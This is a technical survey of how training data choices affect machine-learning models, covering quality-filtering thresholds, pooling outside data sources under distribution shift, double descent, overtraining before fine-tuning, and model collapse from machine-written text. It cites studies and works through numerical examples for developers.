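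Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, were the first to argue that the right threshold changes with the amount of training. They trained models to match images to captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs. A popular filter kept about 10% of the pairs. When training ran for 128 million examples, the filtered set gave 7.5% higher accuracy than the whole pool, averaged over 18 tests. The unfiltered pool was better beyond 450 million examples, by which point a model trained on the filtered set had seen each pair about 35 times.

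They explain this by how quickly the error falls as the number of examples, n, grows. For the best tenth of the pool, the part of the error that training can remove fell roughly as n^−0.18, while for pairs ranked between the top 30% and the top 40% it fell as n^−0.10. The best examples therefore reduced the error faster at first, but each repetition moved their exponent closer to zero. After the fourth pass, they helped less than fresh examples from the weaker group. They used these curves to calculate the best cut for each amount of training: the top 10% for up to 100 million training examples, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

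The same shift appears in text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, mixed a high-quality slice of DCLM text with ordinary text from the same corpus and varied how strictly they chose the slice. The top 5% worked best until about 5 billion training tokens, when the top 10% overtook it. At 30 billion tokens, the top 10% gave a loss of 2.33, while the top 1%, which contained only 26 million tokens, gave 2.80. They measured loss on the text used to teach the classifier what counts as high quality, which should have favored the strictest slice.

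Mixing also makes repetition safer. In experiments that mixed scarce German text into a mostly English corpus, the best number of passes over the German text rose to between 15 and 20, because the fresh English text slowed memorisation. A developer can therefore repeat a small set of excellent text many times if most of the training text is new.

### The case for removing nothing

Mohri and colleagues conclude in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that with enough computing power "the best data filter is no data filter". They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text, all from before 2023. They filtered the smallest sample in each of the five ways in the table, which left about 190 million tokens after the English filter and 14 million after the full pipeline. They then trained models on each version and compared the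 lowest loss achieved with each, at any model size and any number of passes. Across all the experiments, the models ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters.

The test text came from three cleaner sources: a filtered web corpus, a collection of educational pages and a set of machine-written texts. Any advantage from training on the raw sample therefore could not be the result of testing on low-quality text.

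At 15 million parameters, the model trained on the raw sample was still behind those trained on text from the four looser filters after 100 billion training tokens, and it did not seem likely to catch up. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the raw sample than on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models reached this point sooner. The strictest filtered version had only 14 million tokens, so another test increased it to 100 million, more than RefinedWeb's rules had left, but the raw sample still gave better results.

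With larger samples, raw text needed more passes to overtake filtered text. For a model of 1 billion parameters, raw text overtook text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass over 670 million raw tokens, about three passes over 2 billion, and about ten over 10 billion. For an 80-million-parameter model, raw text overtook filtered text on the smallest sample but not on the largest. The benefit of raw text therefore depends on the model growing along with the sample.

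### Why junk may do so little harm

Their tests with added junk, mentioned earlier, support the same conclusion. At 330 million parameters, every mix containing scrambled pages beat the clean sample except the most extreme one, in which scrambled pages made up almost 90% of the text. That mix's loss was still falling when training stopped. Scrambled pages gave no benefit on the first token of a document, where there is no context to show whether the page is scrambled.

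A simple mathematical model suggests why size matters. Take a network that only multiplies its input by a matrix of rank r, where the rank is the number of independent patterns the matrix can hold. The data comes from several tasks, each with one pattern, and the inputs of different tasks never overlap. Mohri and colleagues prove that the lowest possible error is

noise + the sum of σ_j² over all j > r

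where σ_1, σ_2 and so on are the strengths of the patterns in the combined data, strongest first. More frequent patterns are stronger. Suppose 70% of the data is junk with one pattern and 30% is useful text with another, equally clear and unrelated to the first. The squared strengths are then 0.7 and 0.3. With rank 1, the network learns the junk pattern and misses the useful one, so removing the junk would help. With rank 2, it learns both and filtering gains nothing.

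The proof assumes unlimited data and junk that the network can always recognise from the input. Convincing falsehoods break the second assumption, because they put a wrong answer in the same context as the right one. For such cases Mohri and colleagues treat a large model as a weighted vote among similar training examples, and derive how much a filter lowers the loss:

gain = −ln(p + (1 − p) × w/c)

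Here p is the share of relevant examples with the right answer, c is the share of right examples that the filter keeps, and w is the share of wrong ones that it keeps. In a check of astronomy questions, supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by enough to put p at about 0.94. Even a perfect filter, with w = 0, would lower the loss by only 0.07. A filter that kept 1% of the right examples and 2% of the wrong ones would raise the loss by 0.06. A classifier trained to recognise style could easily do this, since a false page may be well written.

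### How far away the crossing is

Mohri and colleagues estimated how much computation it would take for training on the whole 240-trillion-token pool to beat training on the text kept by RefinedWeb's rules. They extrapolated the crossing points in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other four passes over the pool, and both gave about 10^30 arithmetic operations. The largest training runs they cite used about 5 × 10^26, or 2,000 times fewer, and they cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030.

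By the usual rule of 6 × N × D, the first assumption implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained on about 42 passes through the pool, and the second a model of about 170 trillion parameters. The experiments stopped at 7 billion parameters, and their largest sample was 24,000 times smaller than the pool. The date at which raw text becomes the better choice is therefore very uncertain, but the estimate gives no reason to drop filters at current budgets. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is the bottleneck.

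The experiments also leave out several things that could change the result. Their small samples contain few of the duplicates found in a full crawl. The text predates most machine-written web pages, and the search for falsehoods was brief. None of the models went through post-training, so nobody knows whether a model trained on raw text makes an equally good assistant.

All the models were also dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that such models overfit more to repeated data than dense models do. The study also compared five blends of raw and strictly filtered DCLM text. Training on all the raw text without repetition beat repeating the strictly filtered part, but the researchers expect a moderate filter with some repetition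 would beat both.

### The evidence for filtering at current budgets

The most direct evidence for heavy filtering comes from *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025). DCLM's filtered corpus keeps roughly the top tenth of the text that survives RefinedWeb's rules. Models trained for ten passes over this corpus beat models trained for one pass over all the surviving text. The result held at several compute budgets, including one that trained a 12.6-billion-parameter model on 252 billion tokens.

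The result also depended on stronger weight decay, a setting that discourages memorisation. With ten passes, doubling the weight decay raised the average score on 22 tests from 0.489 to 0.523. A single pass over unrepeated, strictly filtered text scored 0.550, so repetition still lowered the score.

This result is compatible with the findings of Mohri and colleagues, because Fang and colleagues gave the looser text one pass, while Mohri and colleagues repeated both sets until more passes over either stopped helping. Fang and colleagues also expect that when data is much scarcer than computing power, a few passes over the looser text would work better than very many over the strict set.

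Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, replaced the single cut with a weight for each quality level. They sorted 3.7 trillion deduplicated tokens of English web text into six bands and trained 27 models of up to 1.2 billion parameters on different mixes. In the formula they fitted, each band contributes

f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR/log K))

units of information. M is the number of unique tokens from the band, f their value, R the number of passes over them, K the total number of training tokens, and λ a constant that depends on model size. As R rises, the last factor approaches 1 and further passes add almost nothing. The formula predicted the loss of larger runs, up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15%.

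They used it to find a mix for a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained on as many tokens as its pool contains. The best mix took 50% of its tokens from the top 5% of the pool, 49% from the next 15%, and almost none from the rest. The model therefore trains on the top band about ten times and the next about three times. This mix beat four others, so strict selection still helps with a token budget of this size.

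Filtering text that is already fairly clean often brings a modest gain. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) trained models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens from three public corpora. They grouped documents by meaning and had a large language model grade a sample from each group. They kept groups that were clearly good, dropped those that were clearly bad, and split the rest into smaller groups to grade again. The language model had to read fewer than 10% of the text chunks. Filtering improved scores by 1% to 5% in relative terms, averaged over eight tests. The comparison models used random samples of the same cleaned corpora, so this result measures only the gain from adding a good classifier to existing rules.

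Removing duplicates may matter more than judging quality. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, a study of more than 2,000 models, fitted curves implying that exact deduplication, which kept 83% of the text, would reduce the computing needed to reach the same loss by a factor of about 100. That number is probably too high. It is an extrapolation, and the error that no amount of training removes fell from 0.50 in the curve without deduplication to 0.05 in the curve with it, which is an implausibly large drop. Keeping only pages with many important links to them did not beat the baseline.

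The same study found that the cleaning method affects how large the model should be. At the computing budget of a large 2024 model, the best number of training tokens per parameter differed by a factor of up to 182 between versions of the corpus. A developer who changes the filter should therefore reconsider the model size.

### Choosing a threshold for a given budget

Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of raw crawl and can afford 1.8 × 10^22 operations for a model of 3 billion parameters. By the 6 × N × D rule, this pays for 1 trillion training tokens. If the crawl shrinks at the rates Mohri and colleagues measured, the main options are:

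| Text kept | Tokens left | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that passes the rules (13%) | 1.3 trillion | 0.8 |
| The best 40% of that by classifier score | 520 billion | 1.9 |
| The full DCLM pipeline (2.1%) | 210 billion | 4.8 |

None of these three options requires extreme repetition, so all are worth testing. With ten times the budget and the same crawl, the strictest option would need 48 passes, and the developer could rule it out as the only source of text. The developer can then choose in six steps.

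1. **Store the scores and delete nothing yet.** The developers of *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026), a set of search models, attached filter results to 1.4 billion pairs of queries and documents and applied the thresholds only at training time. They can change a threshold later without processing the collection again.

2. **Read what the filter would reject.** For *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish language model, the developers first kept only pages graded 3 or higher. When they looked at the pages graded 2, most were real news, recipes and articles. Some had looked like gambling pages because "bet" occurs inside harmless words such as "Betondan". The developers lowered the threshold to 2. This check should cover each subject separately, since a rule that works on news may fail on code.

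3. **Calculate the number of passes for each threshold,** as in the table. Up to about four passes cost little. Around ten can still work with stronger weight decay, and a small slice inside a large supply of fresh text may bear 15 to 20.

4. **Test the options in miniature, with the same number of passes.** The developer can cut the model, the crawl sample and the training tokens to a tenth. Each run then costs 1% of the full budget, and two runs for each of the three thresholds cost 6%. Shrinking the training run but not the crawl would hide the cost of repetition, and the strictest filter would look better than it is.

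5. **Repeat the test at a second size and see whether the best threshold moves.** In *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026), which looked for useful text in the lower quality levels of a web corpus, the ranking of filters in small runs held in larger ones. In the study of more than 2,000 models the rankings often changed with scale, so a single small test is not enough. The developer should compare both the loss and the scores on the tasks that matter, because a stricter filter can improve one and worsen the other.

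6. **Try a sliding scale in place of a sharp cut.** Fang and colleagues had to choose 138 billion training tokens from a pool of 280 billion. Their best method gave more copies to documents with higher scores and fewer to the rest, which kept more variety than taking only the top documents.

If two filtering thresholds perform about equally well, the looser one is the better choice for a developer who may later extend the training run. It keeps more text, so the developer can train for longer before repeated passes over the data stop helping.

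## Testing whether another data source will help or harm

A new source can make a model worse even if every record in it is accurate, because the records may describe different people, places or habits from those in the data the model will process in use. This difference is called distribution shift. A quality filter will usually miss the shift, since no single record is faulty.

### When biased data is better than too little data

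Suppose a hospital wants to know the average of a blood measurement among its own patients, on a scale where the variance between patients is 1. If it averages n of its own records, the expected squared error is 1/n. Another hospital offers m = 900 correct records, but its patients average b = 0.2 higher. Pooling everything gives

squared error = (b × m/(n + m))² + 1/(n + m)

The first term is the bias from the outside records, and the second is the remaining random scatter. If the hospital has 100 records of its own, pooling raises its error from 0.010 to about 0.033. If it has only 10, pooling lowers the error from 0.10 to about 0.04, because the hospital's own average is so uncertain that a slightly biased but more stable one is more accurate.

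If the outside source is very large, the pooled error approaches b², or 0.04. The hospital's own error of 1/n equals that when n = 25. In general, the break-even point is

n = variance / bias²

The large source helps below this threshold and does harm above it. Adding more records from the same source doesn't change this, whereas random label errors average out as the data grows.

Whether pooling helps also depends on the amount of outside data. Pooling breaks even when 1/n + 1/m = b²/variance. With 100 records of its own, the hospital therefore reduces its error by adding up to 33 outside records, but adding more than that increases it. The hospital could also use all 900 outside records and give them less weight. The error is lowest, at 0.008, when its own average gets 80% of the weight and the other hospital's gets 20%. But the hospital has to know the bias to find those weights, and with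 100 records it can estimate the bias only to within about 0.1, half its true size.

### Different inputs and different answers

A new data source can differ from the existing data in which inputs it contains or in which answer it treats as correct for a given input. Suppose a hospital is building a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. A second hospital may treat older patients, so its images look different, though the same signs still indicate pneumonia. A third may record pneumonia only after a laboratory test confirms it, so an image that counts as pneumonia at the first hospital may count as healthy there. The first and third hospitals' records are both accurate by their own definitions, but combining them would train the model on conflicting answers.

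Large models should tolerate a shift in inputs far better than a shift in answers. This follows from Mohri and colleagues' picture of a large model as a weighted vote among similar training examples. Suppose 10 of the first hospital's images closely resemble a new X-ray and all carry the right answer, and an outside source adds 90 images. If the added images look so different that each counts for a hundredth of a vote, they add only 0.9 votes to the original 10, and the right answer keeps at least 91% of the vote whatever their labels. If they look like the first hospital's 10 images and 60% carry the other answer, the right answer gets 46 votes out of 100 and loses.

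Mohri and colleagues tested the tolerance for dissimilar inputs in their junk-text experiments, but they did not train models on conflicting answers, so the argument about those is only theoretical.

### Adding hospitals to a small dataset

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) tested what happens when a hospital adds other hospitals' records to its own. From a public database of intensive-care stays in the United States, they chose the 12 hospitals with the most usable data and took 1,500 stays from each for training and 400 for testing. They trained models to predict which patients would die and scored them by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

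The results varied widely. With a simple statistical model, adding the records of hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

To choose sources in advance, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. Their distance score is the average probability, over the outside hospital's records, that the classifier assigns to the correct hospital. A score near 0.5 means that the records look alike, and a score near 1 means that they are easy to separate. For hospital 199, the score picked useful partners:

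| Training data | AUC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Its own records | 0.842 |
| Plus the three closest hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture from all the hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most distant hospitals | 0.826 |

The score is a weak guide, however. Across all pairs of hospitals, it had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUC from training on one hospital and testing on another, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates had no significant correlation. It was more informative to train a model only on the outside hospital's data and test it at the home hospital. The model's performance there had a correlation of 0.47 with the effect of adding the outside data.

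The test sets were also small. Most of these hospitals had death rates of 5% to 10%, so 400 patients would include only 20 to 40 deaths, and a change of 0.01 in AUC may be noise. The type of model also mattered, since a neural network improved slightly at hospital 443 even with data from the three most distant hospitals added.

### When the source gives away the answer

Pooling can also create a pattern that exists in neither source alone. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of images in one public collection of chest X-rays and 1.3% in another. Images from different hospitals also look different, partly because of their scanners. In the pooled data, an image that looks like the first collection is therefore about five times as likely to show pneumonia as one that looks like the second, though that look is unrelated to illness within either collection. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern in the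 training data with no real connection behind it. A model that relies on it will miss more of the pneumonia cases at the second hospital.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues measured how often adding a data source does harm in *When More is Less* (2023). They used four collections of 100,000 to 243,000 images and nine diagnostic labels, which gave 108 combinations of a first collection, an added collection and a label. For each combination, they split the test images into four groups, the ill and healthy patients at each of the two source hospitals, and recorded the accuracy for the worst group. Adding the second collection lowered this accuracy in 47 cases, or 43%, even though the test included patients from the added hospital. When they kept the total number of training images fixed, the share rose to 51%.

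In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for groups for which guessing from the hospital would give the right answer and fell for the others, as expected if the model was using the hospital as a shortcut. The cues to the hospital are hard to remove, since a network could tell one pair of collections from the other with 99.6% accuracy from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels.

Part of the drop may simply reflect the cut-off for classifying a patient as ill, which affects accuracy. Adding mostly healthy patients to the training data makes a model classify fewer people as ill at the same cut-off. Consistent with this, the harm was usually greater when the added collection had a lower rate of disease.

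*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* separates the two effects better because it also reports the AUC, which does not depend on a cut-off. This 2026 study added outside datasets with an unusually high share of abnormal scans to a breast-screening dataset. The AUC on the original dataset fell with one outside dataset and further with two. At a fixed cut-off, the share of cancers found dropped from about 66% to 53–55%, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared stayed about the same. A model would fail in this way if it had learned to associate cancer with the look of the outside images.

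### What can be done about the shortcut

A common remedy is to balance the sources. Compton and colleagues removed healthy images from the collection with less disease until both had the same disease rate. In the 47 cases where plain pooling had hurt, balancing improved on it in 45, but did better than training on the single hospital's data in only 33. In the 61 cases where plain pooling had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26, probably because it discards data.

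Balancing can fail because it removes only the overall link between hospital and disease. The two can still be related among images with similar features, and a model can still use that relationship.

Researchers have also tried changing the training itself, but so far these methods do not replace careful choice of sources. *Noise Injection* (2025) added random noise to chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients during training. This narrowed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, but it helped less as the training sources became more dissimilar. *Is Exchangeability better than I.I.D to handle Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested training penalties for pooled medical images and found that accuracy fell at the stages where the added images differed most from the originals.

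### Why error can peak as data grows

More data can do harm even without any shift, if the model has about as many parameters as examples. A line has two parameters, so two points determine it exactly. If the points lie at 1.00 and 1.01 on the horizontal axis and measurement errors push their heights 0.1 apart, the line has a slope of 10 even if the true slope is zero. With only one point, many lines fit, and the fitting procedure can choose a flat one. A hundred points won't all fall on one line, so the fit averages out their errors.

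Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, worked this out for a model with d parameters and n examples. If the true parameters have a total squared size of 1 and the noise has variance σ², the avoidable error is approximately

(1 − n/d) + σ² × n/(d − n) when n < d

σ² × d/(n − d) when n > d

While n is below d, the first term falls as the examples contain more information about the true pattern. The noise term rises because fewer parameter settings fit every example exactly, and the remaining ones need extreme values to fit the noise. Near n = d, the noise term dominates. The table uses 1,000 parameters and σ = 0.1.

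| Examples | Error without regularisation | Error with the best regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 990 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1,010 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A developer who went from 900 to 990 examples without regularisation would see the error grow fivefold and might blame the 90 new examples. This pattern, in which error falls, rises and then falls again as examples are added, is called sample-wise double descent.

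Regularisation removes the peak by penalising large parameters. The usual form adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the training error, so the model no longer has to fit the noise exactly. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proved that in this setting the best λ is dσ² divided by the squared size of the true parameters, here 10. With that value or a larger one, an extra example never raises the expected error. The right-hand column comes from the paper's error formula, with a standard approximation for large random matrices.

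The proof requires inputs that vary equally and independently in every direction. Nakkiran and colleagues also constructed a case with uneven noise in which even the best λ does not prevent a rise. In their neural network experiments, however, well-tuned regularisation removed the peak.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Extra pretraining text can improve a base model but make the finished assistant worse. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on example conversations, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 2% to 3% worse on several tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one trained on 1.5 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter model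 showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

They called this catastrophic overtraining and attributed it to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. When they added random changes of a fixed size to the parameters of small models, perplexity rose more in models that had trained on more tokens. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so beyond some amount of pretraining, the damage it does outweighs the benefit of the extra tokens. Smaller fine-tuning steps reduce the damage but can leave the model worse at the new task.

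Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, express the damage as

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × distance² × sharpness

Distance is how far fine-tuning moves the parameters, and sharpness is how steeply the loss curves upwards in that direction. Halving the distance cuts the damage to a quarter.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, dispute that the number of tokens alone causes the problem. They point to the learning rate, the size of the adjustment at each training step, which developers usually reduce towards the end of pretraining. In a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the rate constant for most of the run, sharpness held steady until they lowered the rate, then rose steeply along with forgetting. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.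 The learning rate also doesn't fully explain the results from Springer and colleagues' small models, which all ended at a rate of zero but were still more fragile when trained on more tokens.

Direct comparisons support the role of the learning rate. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models at a constant learning rate. These base models had a higher loss than models whose rate was reduced as usual, but after fine-tuning they scored 0.3 points higher than the best alternative at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 points higher at 8 billion. The advantage persisted when the smaller model was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

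Other changes to pretraining also help. Watts and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more with a method that seeks low sharpness. This reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay improves fine-tuning results, and again the best base model was not always the best after fine-tuning. A developer can therefore often keep the extra text and change the training settings, but should judge the result after fine-tuning.

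### A test for a new source

Before choosing any source, the developer needs to set aside a test set from the place where the model will be used. All records from one patient or customer should go in either the training set or the test set, or the model can score well by recognising that individual. The test set must be large enough to measure accuracy in the smallest important subgroup. At 80% accuracy, the result is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way with 400 cases and by about 12 with 40, so a ten-point drop in a group of 40 could be chance.

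The people who label the developer's own data should then relabel a few hundred records from the new source without seeing the original labels. Frequent disagreement suggests that the two sources label similar records differently, which adding more records from the new source will not fix. The developer should also compare how common each label is in the two sources, because if the difference is large, a model can learn to guess a record's label from its source.

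Shen and colleagues' distance score can help rank candidate sources when there are many. *Predicting data value before collection* (2025) gives a coefficient for ranking sources before anyone has collected outcomes from them. The coefficient assumes that sources differ from the target through many small random changes, so it may miss a single large difference, such as a new definition of a disease.

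The main test is a set of small training runs, all scored on the same test set:

| Training data | What the run shows |
|---|---|
| The developer's own data | The score to beat |
| Own data plus the new source | The full effect of adding it |
| The same mixture, cut to the size of the own data | The effect of the changed mix without the extra quantity |
| Own data plus the source, with equal label rates | Whether a shortcut explains a loss |

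Each run needs several repeats with different random starting points. It also needs its own tuning of regularisation, since a double-descent peak could otherwise make a good source look bad. If the final model will be much larger, the developer should repeat the comparison at a second size, because larger models may tolerate the source better.

The developer should break the results down by subgroup and include the error rates at the cut-off the model will use. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive-care data, adding any other hospital's records to those of hospital 458 raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but lowered it for patients recorded as "Other", a loss that the average alone would not have shown.

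If adding the whole source does harm, the developer can try a tenth or a third of it, or give its records less weight. In the blood-measurement example, adding 900 outside records tripled the hospital's error, but adding 33 or fewer would have reduced it.

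## Using text written by other models

Model-written text can enter a training set in two ways. Web crawls collect some of it unnoticed, because people publish what chatbots write for them and seldom label it. Developers also generate text on purpose, which lets them choose the source material and discard whatever fails a check. Most warnings about models degrading concern the text collected by web crawls.

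### How much of the web models have written

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 releases of Common Crawl. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was lowest, at 11.6%, on the few hundred most central domains, and highest, at 27.5%, among the small businesses, local organisations and personal sites at the edge of the web.

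The estimate depends on how well the researchers corrected for the mistakes of their detection programs. They measured how often the programs raised false alarms on pages from before 2022, when almost no text came from language models, and how much they missed in text known to be machine-written. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Chavda and colleagues (2026) ran one of the same programs on English pages but made no such correction. The program flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026. They counted only pages with significant signs of AI authorship, which may explain part of the gap between this figure and the estimate.

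New web pages contain far more machine-written text than old ones. The Pew Research Center found signs of AI in over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10% to 15% of pages have a date. A developer can reduce the share of machine-written text by using older crawls, which lack recent information, or by favouring the most heavily linked sites.

### How repeated copying loses variety

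Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety when models train repeatedly on text written by earlier models. Repeated fitting of a bell curve shows how it happens:

1. Draw 100 values from the true curve, which has a variance of 1.
2. Calculate the average and variance of those values. The bell curve with that average and variance is the first model.
3. Draw 100 new values from the model and throw the old ones away.
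4. Fit the next model to the new values, and repeat.

When each generation fits a curve to 100 values drawn from the previous curve, the average of those values misses the previous curve's centre slightly, with an expected squared error of 1/100 of its variance. The values' mean squared distance from their own average is smaller than from the true centre by exactly this squared error, so the fitted variance is on average 99% of the previous one. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original.

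A typical run ends lower, at about 13%, because a few runs that drift upwards raise the average. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the 1% bias but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance still shrinks to zero eventually, with probability 1.

Rare material disappears first. If a fact occurs in one document in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it. If the sample misses the fact, a model that reproduces the sample exactly will never output it, and later models trained on that output cannot learn it.

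Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters, which they had fine-tuned on a standard text collection. The model wrote a continuation for every 64-token passage, and the next model trained on those continuations. They repeated this for nine generations. When none of the original text was kept, perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points from the first model's 34. In one example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church builders with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

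The experiment probably exaggerates the speed of collapse. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable passage instead of drawing words at random, so each generation's text was less varied than what the model had learned.

### Keeping the original data

Developers rarely throw away old text when they collect more. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data with adding to it. They trained small language models on children's stories, then trained each later model on stories generated by the one before. The loss on held-out stories rose with each generation when new stories replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the models trained on everything so far. With images of faces, keeping the old data only slowed the decline, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

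They also worked out the error for a linear model. Each generation fits the model to the data, then uses it to produce new labels for the same inputs, with fresh random noise. Let e_n be the shift in the estimate that the noise in batch n would cause on its own. With replacement,

new estimate = old estimate + e_n

The shifts are independent and equally large on average, so after n generations the squared error is n times the first-round error.

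With accumulation, the fit averages all n batches. The first n−1 batches together give the old estimate, and the new batch gives the old estimate plus e_n, so

new estimate = [(n−1) × old estimate + (old estimate + e_n)] / n = old estimate + e_n/n

Squaring the shifts gives the first-round error times 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². This sum is 1.55 at ten generations and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

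The accumulated pool is also larger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third case, in which the developer discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic set each round. The error still grows without limit, but slowly. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first-round error.

| Generation | Old data replaced | Replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
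| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Accumulation limits the damage but doesn't make the synthetic data useful. Ten batches of real data would have cut the error to a tenth or less of its first-round level, while one real batch and nine synthetic ones raise it by 55%.

### Whether a small share still does harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reply that mixing in real data doesn't solve the problem. They proved for linear models and simplified neural networks that if even 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data eventually stops helping. As the dataset grows, the error approaches

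(synthetic share)² × mismatch

where the mismatch measures how far the pattern in the synthetic data departs from the real one. The hospital that pooled its blood measurements with biased outside records faced the same limit. With a 1% share, however, the error that remains is only a ten-thousandth of the mismatch, which may be too small to notice. With a 24% share, like that of the web in 2026, it is nearly 6%.

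Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean error that stops falling, so both results can be true. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) concludes that error is unlikely to grow without limit when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data. It still predicts that some rare material will disappear, though how much and how fast is unclear.

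Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, used bell curves to study a case that neither result covers, in which the web keeps gaining human text but nobody can separate it from the rest. In each round, the new data mixes real values with values from the current model, and the next model trains on all the data so far. They proved that the model converges on the true curve as long as a fixed share of each round's data is real, however small that share is. The limit that Dohmatob and colleagues found does not apply here, because the model that produces the synthetic data keeps improving, so the mismatch shrinks.

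If less than half of each round is synthetic, the model's average approaches the true one about as fast as with real data alone, but above half, progress slows. When 90% of the data is synthetic, ten times as much data reduces the squared error by about 37%, compared with 90% when all of it is real. Real language is much more complicated than a bell curve, so the halfway point is not a safe limit for a web crawl. But the result suggests that identifying machine text becomes more valuable as its share grows.

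### Generating text on purpose

Developers who generate training text usually have a model rewrite existing documents. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), for example, a model rewrote each web page several times as an encyclopedia article, and the training data combined these articles with the original pages. The articles averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for a typical page, so rewriting probably loses some detail. Because each article starts from a real page, errors do not build up over generations as they do in model collapse.

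In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated more than a trillion tokens to compare ways of rewriting web text. Models trained on text rewritten as tables, mathematics problems, lists of questions and answers, or tutorials were consistently better than models trained on carefully filtered web text. They used the findings to build an open dataset of 486 billion tokens, which beat earlier synthetic datasets and cost up to 30 times less to generate.

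*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports the gain at a larger scale. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on 180 billion tokens, scored 7.1 percentage points higher with its rewritten text than with RedPajama, an open web corpus, and 2.6 points higher than with an earlier synthetic dataset. The comparison was run by the developers of a data-curation platform that includes the method, so they had an interest in the result. Better rewriting models did not reliably produce better training text, so the most capable one may not be worth its price.

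Developers already use such methods on a large scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), a data-curation company generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion were rewritten web text. The largest Trinity model trained on 17 trillion tokens in total.

The best proportion of synthetic text depends on its type. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) mixed three types with ordinary Common Crawl text and tested which share gave the lowest loss.

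| Synthetic text | Best share in smaller runs | Best share in larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages rewritten in a high-quality style | About 30% | About 30% |
| Web pages rewritten as questions and answers | About 50% | About 30% |
| Textbook-style text | Often under 5% | Higher, but generally below the other two |

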